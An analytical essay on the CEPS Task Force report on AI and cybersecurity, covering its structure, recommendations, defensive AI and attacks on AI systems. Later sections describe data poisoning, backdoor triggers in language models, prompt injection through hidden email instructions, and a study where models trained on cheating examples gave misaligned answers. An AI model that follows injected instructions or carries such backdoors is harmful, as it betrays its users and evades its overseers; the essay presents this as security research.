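# The CEPS Task Force's distinction between AI for cybersecurity and cybersecurity for AI

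## The Task Force and how its report divides the subject

AI for cybersecurity means using artificial intelligence to protect computer systems and networks. Cybersecurity for AI means protecting AI systems from attack. For example, an email filter that learns to recognise fraud is AI for cybersecurity, while stopping a fraudster from tampering with the messages the filter learns from is cybersecurity for AI.

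In May 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an independent policy research institute in Brussels, published a report that treats AI for cybersecurity and cybersecurity for AI as halves of one subject. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), describes what AI can do for people who defend networks and how attackers can turn AI systems against their owners, and it closes with seventeen recommendations. CEPS had published a preview of the recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence and cybersecurity* (2021), on 21 April 2021, the same day the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act.

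### Machine learning and cyberattacks

Older AI programs follow rules a programmer has written out in full. Machine learning, the main tool in today's AI, works from examples instead. Pupillo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that sorts whole numbers into even and odd. A programmer could write a rule that divides each number by two and checks for a remainder. Or the programmer could collect many numbers, label each as even or odd, and feed them to a network of nodes joined by links. Each link has a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network answers correctly often enough, say for 97% of the numbers in a test. The result is a model. Its weights usually then stay fixed, but some systems keep adjusting them after release as new data comes in.

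A trained model follows a rule that nobody wrote down, and in a large neural network that rule is hard to work out from the weights. This makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on inputs unlike its training data, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it to defend a computer network.

A cyberattack is an attempt to steal data from a computer system, disrupt it or take control of it. Attackers usually get in through a vulnerability, a mistake in the code or hardware that they can exploit. Vulnerabilities are usually fixed with a patch, a corrected piece of software. A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone could attack it. An AI system has the ordinary attack surface of software and hardware, and machine learning enlarges it. An attacker can tamper with the training data, and a patch will not repair a model trained on bad data. An attacker can also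 tamper with the objects and signals that the finished model takes in.

### Who took part

A CEPS Task Force is a temporary group of company staff, officials and researchers whose discussions feed into a report by a few named rapporteurs. Years after the cybersecurity Task Force, CEPS recruited for a different one on the EU's Apply AI Strategy. It offered members of the transport track an early look at drafts and "a structured way to shape priorities before positions harden" (CEPS, 2026). The offer suggests why companies join.

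Lorenzo Pupillo, who headed CEPS's cybersecurity work, coordinated the group on AI and cybersecurity. His fellow rapporteurs were Stefano Fantin, a legal researcher at KU Leuven; Afonso Ferreira, a research director at CNRS, the French national research organisation; and Carolina Polito, a research assistant at CEPS. Their advisory board members were Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Marc Stoecklin of IBM Research and the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo.

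The Task Force's web page, CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, lists four meetings. The group took stock of the field on 10 September 2019, met again in October and December, and presented a paper to Commission officials on 22 January 2020. The paper evaluated a checklist for trustworthy AI that the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had drafted. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that took part, recalls "extremely positive feedback" from Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. After the pandemic began, the group continued online until March 2021. Pupillo and colleagues published the final report on 28 May.

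Annex II of the report lists the Task Force's members. Business was the largest group, with eighteen entries for companies, trade associations or technical bodies. Four of these firms mainly sell security products: F-Secure, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Vectra AI. Microsoft, Huawei and SAP also sent people, as did consultancies such as Accenture, Deloitte and Wavestone, and financial firms including JP Morgan, Visa and Zurich Insurance. The EU members were the Commission, the Parliament, the Council's secretariat, the European Central Bank, the European Investment Bank, the European Defence Agency and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. NATO and the OECD were also members. The annex lists five universities and think tanks and only two civil society groups, Homo Digitalis and the Humanity of Things Agency.

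Apostolos Malatras represented ENISA in the Task Force as an observer, as did the participants from NATO and the European Central Bank for their institutions. He was still in contact with other participants in November 2025, when ENISA's *External meeting calendar* records him meeting CEPS and Wavestone.

Members contributed material to the report as well as comments. A Microsoft team wrote the section on standards. McAfee supplied the list of reasons why companies are turning to AI for defence, and Palo Alto Networks supplied the figures on new malware that introduce the case for automated detection. Vectra, which sells AI for threat detection, cites its experience in that field when it calls itself "a key contributor" in a company blog post, *New think tank report shapes EU thinking on AI and cybersecurity*. Some of the case for AI as a defensive tool therefore comes from its vendors, which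 is a reason to discount it a little. Outsiders also contributed. Homo Digitalis helped with the pages on privacy and data governance, and Taddeo and Bryson, neither of them a vendor, wrote some of the most sceptical passages about trusting AI.

### Two halves

In the fourth section of Part I, "AI for cybersecurity and cybersecurity for AI", Pupillo and colleagues call the relationship between AI and cybersecurity "twofold". They say they will explore first how adopting AI can enhance cybersecurity, and then how cybersecurity for AI "needs to be developed to make systems safe and secure". They also warn that attackers will use AI for faster and better-targeted attacks, but they do not make this a separate part of the division.

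The report usually uses the phrase "cybersecurity for AI". ENISA and others also use "cybersecurity of AI", and the report itself uses "security of AI" when discussing what research ENISA might monitor. The change of preposition doesn't affect the meaning. The chapter on data protection names "securing AI" and "using AI for cybersecurity" as the report's two use cases, so the distinction was plainly meant to apply throughout.

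| | AI for cybersecurity | Cybersecurity for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the report | Part II, "Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity" | Part III, "Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence" |
| Main contents | AI as a defensive tool, malicious uses of AI, ethics, trust and reliability | Attack surface, kinds of attack, threat model, secure development |
| Recommendations | 1 to 11 | 12 to 17 |
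| Stated purpose of the recommendations | To ease the adoption of AI in cybersecurity in Europe | To make AI systems safe and reliable |

Part II is about twice as long as Part III. Part IV, on policy, draws on both.

The distinction predates 2021. The Task Force planned its first autumn around it, with meetings called "AI for Cybersecurity" on 29 October 2019 and "Cybersecurity for AI" on 5 December. Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020) also used it in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, their January paper on the Commission's checklist. They describe the group as focusing on both areas, and they checked, among other things, whether the list treated attacks on AI as fundamentally different from traditional cyberattacks. ENISA's terms of reference for a working group on AI, which refer to its 2020 work programme, include the same two ideas, that people can manipulate an AI system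 to change its results and that they can use AI techniques in security operations.

Pupillo and colleagues cite an older source, *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They credit it with acknowledging "the dual nature of AI and cybersecurity". They also note its finding that machine learning often does not withstand malicious attacks, and its call for more research into that weakness.

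*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security* (2018), subtitled "a Dual Perspective", uses "dual" in a different sense. It pairs beneficial AI, which improves security, with malicious AI, which lowers it. The CEPS distinction is between AI that protects and AI that needs protecting. These categories do not correspond to the 2018 ones, since a company's defensive AI is beneficial and also a target. In their April 2021 preview, the rapporteurs used both distinctions, describing AI as a sword and a shield before sorting their proposals into AI for cybersecurity and cybersecurity for AI.

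### Recommendations that sit under the wrong heading

Recommendations 12 to 17 concern the security of AI systems, in line with their heading. They cover testing before deployment, attack detection, secure development, record-keeping, auditing and incident response plans. The eleven recommendations under "AI for cybersecurity" are more mixed, and at least three are mostly about securing AI.

Recommendation 2 is that public bodies should enforce and test "the security requirements for AI systems" when they buy them. It makes ethical and safety principles a condition for buying AI in "certain critical sectors", and nothing in it is specific to AI that defends networks. The idea comes from a passage in Part IV on accountability in organisations that deploy AI "(including for cybersecurity)", where defensive AI is one case among many.

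Recommendation 4 is that standards and certification should support the reliability of AI rather than its trustworthiness. The report defines trust as delegating a task without control over it, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control, including the power to stop it. To harden AI systems, the report recommends that companies develop models in-house, because an attacker who breaches a cloud service may reach both the model and its training data. It also recommends adversarial training, in which AI systems are pitted against one another to expose weaknesses and make a model more robust. Finally, it recommends that companies run a clone of the system in a controlled setting, so that they notice when the deployed original starts to behave differently.

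In Part IV, Pupillo and colleagues apply this advice to standards "for AI in cybersecurity", drawing on a 2019 article by Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi. There the advice is about protecting AI that is itself used for defence, so it could fairly go under either heading. The recommendation drops the words "in cybersecurity" and so covers AI in general. Recommendation 15, under "Cybersecurity for AI", suggests other ways to improve reliability, such as adding randomness or combining several models. It is hard to see why adversarial training should go under one heading and these techniques under the other.

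Recommendation 5 is for "AI cybersecurity certification", coordinated by ENISA, with assessments of an AI product's security before deployment and throughout its life. It overlaps with recommendation 12, on testing AI systems before use, and recommendation 14, on security from first idea to deployment and after.

Recommendation 7, on interpreting EU data protection law, explicitly covers both AI for cybersecurity and "applications aimed at making AI secure". Recommendation 10, on military and civilian cooperation, includes as one option a reference architecture for cybersecurity "specifically for AI applications".

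The body of the report has a similar overlap. Section 3.3 of Part II reproduces a Microsoft list of eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning and then describes four kinds in more detail. This is cybersecurity for AI, and Part III covers some of the same material. The list appears in Part II because the report sorts threats there into those that AI expands, those it introduces and those whose character it changes, and it puts attacks on AI systems in the last group. The title of Part II, "Artificial Intelligence *in* Cybersecurity", is broad enough to include these attacks, but the heading over the recommendations is too narrow.

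The sorting also changed during the Task Force's work. The CEPS agenda for the December 2019 meeting on "Cybersecurity for AI" included malicious uses of AI and sharing threat data, but the final report puts both under "AI for cybersecurity", as recommendations 1 and 3. The April 2021 preview already had procurement and certification under that heading, so their placement was not a late editing mistake.

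A good defence of the arrangement is that it serves the stated purpose of recommendations 1 to 11, which is to ease adoption. A bank or a hospital will not trust its network to a defensive AI that an intruder can fool. Requirements for secure AI, and a certificate to prove that a product meets them, remove a reason not to buy. In the preview, CEPS cites a finding that more than 60% of companies adopting AI regard the cybersecurity risks it creates as the most relevant ones. ENISA had also said in its terms of reference that it is essential to develop measures "to ensure that AI itself is secure" before considering AI as a tool for cybersecurity.

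That is a sound argument about what buyers need. It fits recommendation 4 best, given where the advice came from, and gives much weaker support to procurement rules that would cover AI in any critical sector. The argument is also too broad, because the same bank would want its defensive AI tested in advance, monitored and open to audit, which would put recommendations 12 to 17 under "AI for cybersecurity" as well.

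A simpler explanation may be that the rapporteurs sorted the recommendations partly by who has to act. They introduce recommendations 1 to 11 as "specific EU policy measures", and procurement rules, standards and certification schemes are matters for public authorities. Much of the work from recommendation 12 onwards falls to companies and other organisations. The objections recorded in the footnotes fit this reading. Some participants worried that compulsory testing would stifle innovation, that the technology for detecting attacks was immature, that keeping test records might be intrusive, and that full auditability would cost too much. All four objections concern recommendations 12 to 17. No one recorded an objection to certification or to the security requirements in procurement, where the duty falls first on public authorities and later on companies.

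## Using AI to defend systems, and where attackers' use of AI belongs

### Robustness, resilience and response

According to Pupillo and colleagues, AI can help defend a computer system by making it more robust, making it more resilient, and improving its response to an attack. They call this the 3R model and take it from a 2019 article, *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*, by Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi.

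In this model, robustness is a property of the defended system, which need not contain AI. A robust system keeps its configuration and continues working when disturbed, for example by a faulty input. Developers can use AI to test for robustness. Self-testing software compares how a program should run with how it is running, and corrects the difference. AI tools can also review source code, which programmers otherwise do for one another by hand. Amazon released one such tool, CodeGuru, in June 2020. Taddeo and colleagues expect this kind of work to lower the black-market price of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet patched.

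A resilient system keeps functioning during an attack by changing how it operates. AI helps mainly by detecting that something is wrong. Older security software compares files with a database of signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Palo Alto Networks told the Task Force that about 592,000 new malware files appear every day, far too many for people to classify. Anomaly detection needs no signatures because a model learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags departures from it, such as slight delays in an exchange that otherwise looks routine. But harmless oddities also set off alarms, and a careful intruder can imitate normal traffic. Vendors therefore train models on the behaviour that attackers find hardest to avoid, and retrain some of them daily.

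The evidence for how well this works is thin. Pupillo and colleagues report that intruders in Europe went unnoticed for about 177 days in 2019 and that AI has "dramatically reduced" this time. They give no later figure, and their source is a talk at a CEPS conference.

Response means acting against an attack, if necessary without waiting for a person. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven AI systems worked without human instructions to patch their own flaws and exploit those of their opponents. Everyday products take milder steps, such as cutting off part of a network or setting up a decoy computer that adapts to what the intruder does. In a Capgemini survey that Pupillo and colleagues cite, detection was the most common use of AI in cybersecurity, at 51%, and response the least common, at 18%. Taddeo warned the Task Force that an automated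 counterattack could escape its users' control and escalate into physical conflict. She also warned that analysts who leave detection to machines may lose the skill to do it themselves.

### Catching route hijackers

The most detailed example of defensive AI in the report concerns internet routing. The internet joins about 70,000 separate networks, and each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it holds. The Border Gateway Protocol, which carries these announcements, has no built-in way to verify them, so a network can falsely claim another network's addresses and receive their traffic. Criminals have used this technique, called route hijacking, to send spam and steal bitcoins.

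Researchers at MIT and the University of California San Diego trained a model to recognise networks that repeatedly hijack internet addresses. Pupillo and colleagues base their account on a talk by David Clark, one of the researchers, and on *Using machine learning to hunt down cybercriminals*, an article from his laboratory, MIT CSAIL. They list three signs of a hijacker: its announcements soon vanish, it announces many more blocks of addresses than other networks, and the blocks often come from several countries. They report that announcements last two years on average for legitimate networks and 50 days for hijackers.

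The study makes more cautious claims. In *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* (2019), Testart, Richter and colleagues started with 23 networks that operators had repeatedly accused of hijacking on a mailing list, and 217 that the researchers had good reason to consider legitimate. They computed 52 features of each network's behaviour from five years of routing data, recorded every five minutes. The median announcement lasted 27 days for the known hijackers and 264 days for the legitimate networks.

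The figure of 50 days is closer to a result from a different comparison. Testart and colleagues ran the trained model on 19,103 networks, and it flagged 934. The median announcement lasted 48 days for flagged networks and 598 days for the rest. If the report's figure comes from this comparison, it describes suspected hijackers, not known ones. The comparison is also partly circular, because the model's flags were based in part on how long announcements lasted.

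Many of the networks the model flagged were legitimate. Among the 240 networks with known labels, it flagged all 23 hijackers but also six legitimate networks, so about one flag in five was wrong. Two of the six belonged to Verisign, which protects customers against floods of malicious traffic. During an attack, such a company announces the customer's addresses as its own to draw in the traffic and filter it, which looks like hijacking in routing data. Typing errors caused other false alarms. One flagged network number belonged to a company that had closed 20 years earlier, and it kept reappearing because engineers elsewhere had misconfigured their routers.

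The model still narrowed the search. After Testart and colleagues removed the obvious errors and the protection services, 10.6% of the remaining suspects were on a blacklist of networks run by spammers and other criminals, compared with 1.1% of the networks the model had not flagged. *Serial BGP hijackers*, by Jaw, Müller and colleagues, reports a later test with data up to 2023, which got similar results from a small fraction of the data. Their model flagged 766 networks, 279 of which the earlier model had also flagged, and it too produced false positives.

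Pupillo and colleagues write that the MIT model lets operators deal with hijackers in advance. Testart and colleagues warn against using the model in its current form to block traffic automatically. They add that hijackers who knew what it looked for could change their announcements to evade it.

### Reliance without trust

Taddeo wrote the report's section on how much defenders should leave to an AI system. She argues that they should rely on defensive AI without trusting it, because they must stay able to supervise the system and stop it.

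She argues that to justify trusting another party with an unsupervised task, we need to be able to predict how it will behave, and we usually base that prediction on its record. This is difficult with AI because attacks on it are hard to detect. An attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden association that leaves the system behaving normally until a certain trigger appears. Even then, the change may be too small to notice. Testing provides limited reassurance because nobody can try every possible input. A good record doesn't help much either, because a corrupted system whose trigger hasn't yet appeared can have the same record as a sound one.

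Taddeo and colleagues propose the three controls behind recommendation 4 (in-house development, adversarial training and a monitored clone) rather than concluding that defenders should avoid AI. They acknowledge that each control has limits. In-house development rules out many, but not all, attacks that depend on outside services. The benefit of adversarial training depends on how good the simulated attacker is. The clone takes the most work, since the supplier has to expose it to regular mock attacks and continuously compare the deployed system with it. Someone also has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm, setting the threshold low enough to catch attacks but high enough to avoid overwhelming staff with alerts.

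They concede that all this may cost too much for ordinary commercial products. Small firms might adopt only part of it, while systems that protect national security or critical infrastructure should have all of it.

If an attacker corrupted the model before the supplier copied it, the clone has the same backdoor, and the other controls only partly cover this weakness. Both systems will go wrong together when given the same inputs, and if their inputs differ, a difference in behaviour may not indicate tampering. A clone is therefore most useful against tampering after deployment, especially in a system that keeps learning. For earlier tampering, the defender depends on the supplier having kept the training data clean.

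The argument applies to far more than AI. Nobody can test every input to a large conventional program, and an employee's clean record doesn't prove that no one has bribed them. Security teams supervise both. But AI makes the problem worse, because an engineer who suspects ordinary code can read it, while a backdoor in a neural network is spread across weights that no one knows how to read in that way.

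The dispute is partly about words, since hardly any organisation hands its security to AI without supervision, and people who call for "trustworthy AI" usually want oversight too. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, subtitled "A European approach to excellence and trust", lists human oversight among its possible requirements for high-risk uses. Taddeo's distinction matters in practice for certification. Tests done before sale cannot show how a system will behave once attackers have had a year to work on it, so a useful certification scheme must also require monitoring after the sale.

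Taddeo and colleagues' hypothetical threat-detection system also shows why the report's two halves are hard to keep apart. The system has a backdoor that lets an attacker ensure a particular attack on the network goes undetected. Installing the detector is AI for cybersecurity and checking it for backdoors is cybersecurity for AI, but a defender who skips the check may have no defence at all. The same is true whenever the defender's tool is an AI system. The distinction is still useful for separating the two tasks, though both may have to be done on the same system.

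### Attackers who use AI

Malicious use of AI is harder to fit into this distinction. In March 2019, fraudsters used AI-based software to imitate a chief executive's voice and demand a transfer of €220,000. The fraud falls outside both categories because it involved neither the use of AI for protection nor an attack on an AI system.

Pupillo and colleagues devote a long chapter in Part II to such cases, arguing that cheap computing and openly published software are giving small groups abilities that once required a large company or a wealthy government. But they have no category for these cases, and their recommendation on malicious use appears under "AI for cybersecurity", a label that fits fraud poorly.

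Others, including ENISA in December 2020, add malicious use as a third category. In *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, Schröer, Pajola and colleagues (2025) set aside the constructive uses of AI in security and divide the threats in two. "Adversarial AI" covers attacks on AI, and "offensive AI" covers the deliberate use of AI to violate the security or privacy of any target. They wrote the article partly because they kept finding researchers and journalists who confused the two.

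A third category gives the voice fraud a place, but the categories still overlap. Schröer and colleagues point out that the target of offensive AI may be another AI. Someone may also defeat a chatbot's safeguards to get its help with a different attack, which makes the chatbot first a target and then a tool. Defenders also use adversarial techniques, as in adversarial training.

It makes sense for the report to discuss attackers' and defenders' uses of AI in one chapter, because both often rely on the same capability. Sorting AI systems by what they can do would not produce a separate group of malicious ones. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help developers fix them and criminals exploit them. The machines in DARPA's contest fixed and exploited flaws at the same time.

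This is a good reason to include the chapter, but not to leave out the category. The report's two halves are defined by purpose, and a defender and a thief have different purposes even when they use identical software. They also call for different policies. A government that wants more hospitals to adopt defensive AI might pay for training or clarify data protection law. One that wants fewer criminals to have powerful AI has to consider export controls or limits on what researchers publish, and these can hinder defenders. Pupillo and colleagues discuss both kinds of policy, and a third heading would have made the conflict between them easier to see.

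### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In 2021 Pupillo and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor to say whether attackers or defenders gain more when both use the same AI capability. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued in 2018 that AI might help defenders more, because defence had depended heavily on people and people were its weak point. They also cite Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of international security, who argues that the balance depends on the costs and benefits of each operation and disputes the common belief that attackers have a general advantage online.

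The report misstates the view of Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi. It says they think AI favours defence tactically but turns the strategic situation "in favour of the attacker". Their article says that AI offers defenders a strategic advantage as well, because it can change the dynamics that have favoured offence. Their examples are the falling value of zero-day vulnerabilities and the ability to respond to unidentified attackers. The report quotes both examples, but in a footnote to its sentence about tactics.

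The question is more urgent now that AI models can find flaws quickly and in large numbers. In July, ENISA (2026) reported in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from years to months, and potentially to hours or minutes. Attackers may have a working exploit before a fix exists. One company told the agency that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using tools based on the most advanced AI models, the number rose to about 500 a day.

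That company was looking for flaws to fix, so the figures are also evidence of what defenders can do. But once flaws are found, an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to confirm each report, write a patch, check that it doesn't introduce a new flaw, and install it without breaking anything. In many organisations a committee must approve the change, and ENISA thinks such committees are too slow when an attack may take minutes. Even minor flaws now need attention, because AI models can combine several of them into a working attack.

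ENISA recommends defensive AI that detects and responds at machine speed, but it also wants people to review what the AI does, and these aims are in tension. The agency says that operators of critical services may have to let software install patches without human approval, and accepts that some of those patches will cause outages. The control in Taddeo's idea of reliance may therefore have to consist of limits set in advance and a reliable way to stop the system, since a person can't always approve each step.

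The paper doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. ENISA chose to concentrate on the dangers, and some of its figures on the speed of attacks come from the security industry. It expects AI to help developers secure their code in the long run, but its immediate worry is old software that no one maintains and small companies that can't afford the best models. On this account, attackers gain most in the next few years, against the organisations that are slowest to patch.

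## Protecting AI systems from attack

An AI system is software running on hardware, so installing security patches promptly protects it much as it would any other computer system. In Part III, Pupillo and colleagues argue that this is necessary but not enough. They want extra protection for the training phase, the system's interactions with its environment, and any changes it undergoes while in use.

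### Three classes of system

The CEPS Task Force divides AI systems into rule-based systems, static machine learning systems whose weights stay fixed after release, and evolving machine learning systems that continue training.

Each class of system is vulnerable to the kinds of attack possible on the one before. An attacker can break into a rule-based system through a bug or feed it false information. A static machine learning system has the same weaknesses, and an attacker can also corrupt its training data. An evolving system keeps training, so anyone who can send it input may also be able to teach it. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within a day.

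Evolving systems are also harder to test. F-Secure, which wrote the report's pages on them, points out that a tester would have to try every input in every order, because the output depends on what the system has learned since release. It recommends constant monitoring instead, with operators checking that new inputs resemble the training data, watching how the weights change, and comparing the system's decisions with those of the original version.

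### Input attacks and data poisoning

In an input attack, someone alters the input to a finished model. Pupillo and colleagues give the example of a small piece of white tape that makes a model mistake a stop sign for a green light. People can't notice other alterations, such as slight changes to a photo's pixels, or sounds too high to hear that a digital assistant's microphone picks up. Attackers find these alterations most easily when they have a copy of the model and can calculate which small change will mislead it. Companies often make this easier by publishing their models.

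In the report, Pupillo and colleagues misclassify an input attack as tampering with the model. Researchers got a model to classify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle by altering the turtle, without changing the model.

Large language models have introduced a new type of attack, prompt injection, which became prominent after the Task Force had finished. Schröer and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in an email signature or a document's footnotes, where an AI assistant reads them and may follow them. An older spam filter is immune because it doesn't follow instructions.

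In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, either by replacing good records or by manipulating what the records describe, so that the resulting model is flawed. For example, a system meant to recognise enemy aircraft might learn to miss certain ones.

Pupillo and colleagues write that software patches cannot cure these attacks, because the attacker has altered a physical object, such as by putting tape on a sign, or corrupted what the model learned. Later in Part III, however, they write that AI systems "can ideally be patched like any other IT system". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "patched" has a looser meaning in the second. Developers can repair a system by stopping it from learning, restoring an earlier version or retraining it on clean data, but someone first has to work out which data was bad or when the tampering began. Part IV has a better account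 of how AI differs from ordinary software. People know how to fix flaws in ordinary software once they find them, but they often know about a weakness in an AI system and have no remedy for it.

### The five layers

The report's threat model, a structured way to identify threats, has five layers. The infrastructure layer is the hardware, including specialised AI chips, whose security Pupillo and colleagues consider neglected. The data layer is the training data, which should be relevant, unbiased and uncorrupted. At the model layer, they sort attacks by whether the motive is to expose the training data, corrupt the model's behaviour, slip an input past the model, or copy it. The algorithmic layer consists of design choices, such as the depth of a neural network, and the resulting weights. The operational layer is everything around the deployed system, from unfiltered inputs to the physical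 parts of a smart car.

The layers work better as a checklist than as a classification because one attack can belong to several. Under the algorithmic layer, for instance, Pupillo and colleagues describe an attack that recovers a network's secret weights by measuring how much power the hardware uses. The attacker exploits the infrastructure and obtains a copy of the model, so the attack belongs to at least three layers. The labels also vary between authors. Pupillo and colleagues call a disguised input an attack on availability, because the correct answer is no longer available, while Schröer and colleagues class it as an attack on integrity.

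### The drug-dosage experiment

Pupillo and colleagues illustrate poisoning with an AI system for drug dosage, reporting that adding 8% erroneous data could change the dosage by 75.06% for half of the patients using it. These figures match the original study, but no patients were using the system. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) used existing records of people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

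The researchers' model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient, such as genetic data or other medicines, by a weight and adds the results to predict a dose. They trained it on a third of their 1,400 records, so 8% would be roughly 40 invented patients. To design these, their program trained the model on a mixture of real and false records, measured its error, changed the false records to raise that error, and repeated these steps until the error stopped growing. The attacker in this version knows the training data, but false records designed on a different sample did similar damage.

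Most of their results are for a poisoning rate of 20%, and the figure for 8% appears in only one sentence. At 20%, the predicted dose changed by about 139% or more for half of the patients. A doctor might well notice errors this large. The attack aimed to make the predictions as wrong as possible, but a poisoner who wanted to go undetected would settle for smaller errors.

Pupillo and colleagues also leave out the study's defence, an algorithm called TRIM, which fits the model, sets aside the records that fit worst, refits the model, and repeats. This kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in most tests. Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. If TRIM finds the best possible solution, then for the simplest type of regression its average error on a share 1 − α of the genuine records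 is at most 1 + α/(1 − α) times the unpoisoned model's error, or 1.25 times when α is 20%. The limit is not guaranteed in practice, because TRIM may not find the best solution. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger later tested a new defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it was effective against the attacks they considered (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, 2020).

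### Poisoning large language models

The percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor measure of the danger to large language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is of limited use to an attacker, but Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. They did this during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share.

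Standard tests can miss the damage done by poisoned training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Checking the models' answers against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but the reported accuracy score implies that about one in five flagged items was harmless.

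Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen the poison's effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

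The researchers suggest that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training tends to link the German to writing numbers. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect on its own. The language models were small, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, but the result is a problem for anyone who checks datasets one at a time, because a batch that looks harmless in isolation can create a backdoor when a developer combines it with other data.

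Clean data can also help. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. An evolving system may therefore recover from some attacks as well as being open to more, which the three classes don't reflect.

### What counts as an attack

Pupillo and colleagues define an attack on an AI system as "its purposeful manipulation to cause it to malfunction", and stress that it need not happen online. They give the example of a footballer due to play in the Champions League. An opponent leaves a phone next to the player's and then declares himself ill with Covid-19. The player's contact-tracing app warns him that he has been near an infected person, so he has to quarantine and misses the match.

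The story comes from *Le traçage anonyme, dangereux oxymore* (Bonnetain, Canteaut et al., 2020), a warning about contact-tracing apps by specialists in cryptography, security and law. The paper doesn't describe the apps as AI. It uses the story to explain why users shouldn't be able to declare themselves ill without medical confirmation. The systems proposed in Europe seemed likely to require that confirmation, and a single-use code from a health professional would prevent the trick.

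Whether the definition covers this case depends on what "malfunction" means. The app detected a nearby phone, received a report of illness and sent a warning, exactly as designed. Pupillo and colleagues evidently mean something broader, since they say the trick stops the system as a whole from functioning as intended. But they also count puncturing the tyres of a smart ambulance as an attack on a machine learning system, and a definition that broad gives an AI engineer little idea of what to protect. It also groups together attacks that need different defences. A more robust model might recognise a stop sign with tape on it, but better distance measurements would not have helped the footballer, who needed the app to have a better rule about who can report an illness.

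In another respect, the definition is too narrow because it leaves out attacks that don't make a system malfunction. A thief can copy a model, or work out whose records were in its training data, without affecting how it works. Pupillo and colleagues list both as attacks, so their list goes beyond their definition. An attacker may copy a model to prepare to make the original malfunction, but stealing trade secrets or medical information is harmful in itself. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) avoids the problem by defining AI security as resilience against intentional attacks that preserves a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. This definition covers theft because theft breaches confidentiality.

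The word "purposeful" excludes accidents, but Part III also discusses them. F-Secure warns that a self-driving car may not look out for deer on a forest road unless its training covered them. This failure involves no attack and is usually described as a safety problem.

### Where security ends and safety begins

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. They compare this to sending a message. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, reveals accidental errors in transmission, but someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

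Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, put more weight on what people are trying to protect. They use "safety" for addressing the harmful consequences of AI failures and "security" for protecting particular components or properties of a system. One incident can then involve both. Keeping false records out of the warfarin data would be a security task, while keeping a wrong dose from reaching a patient would be a safety task. Others use "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses the term to include malicious use.

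In theory, intent clearly separates attacks from accidental failures, but investigators often can't detect it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical poisoned model that misses cancers in certain groups of patients. Its errors resemble known inequalities in health care, so no one suspects sabotage for years.

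A model can acquire something like a backdoor even without an attacker. Some developers train models on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, hoping that the models will behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, much like a model without this training. Mixing in ordinary examples raised the rate to about 16%. A developer could do this in good faith and produce the same model as a saboteur who used the same training.

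Intent matters for assigning blame and anticipating an opponent who adapts, but asking which component failed and what harm followed is more useful for finding and repairing a fault.

### Remedies and objections

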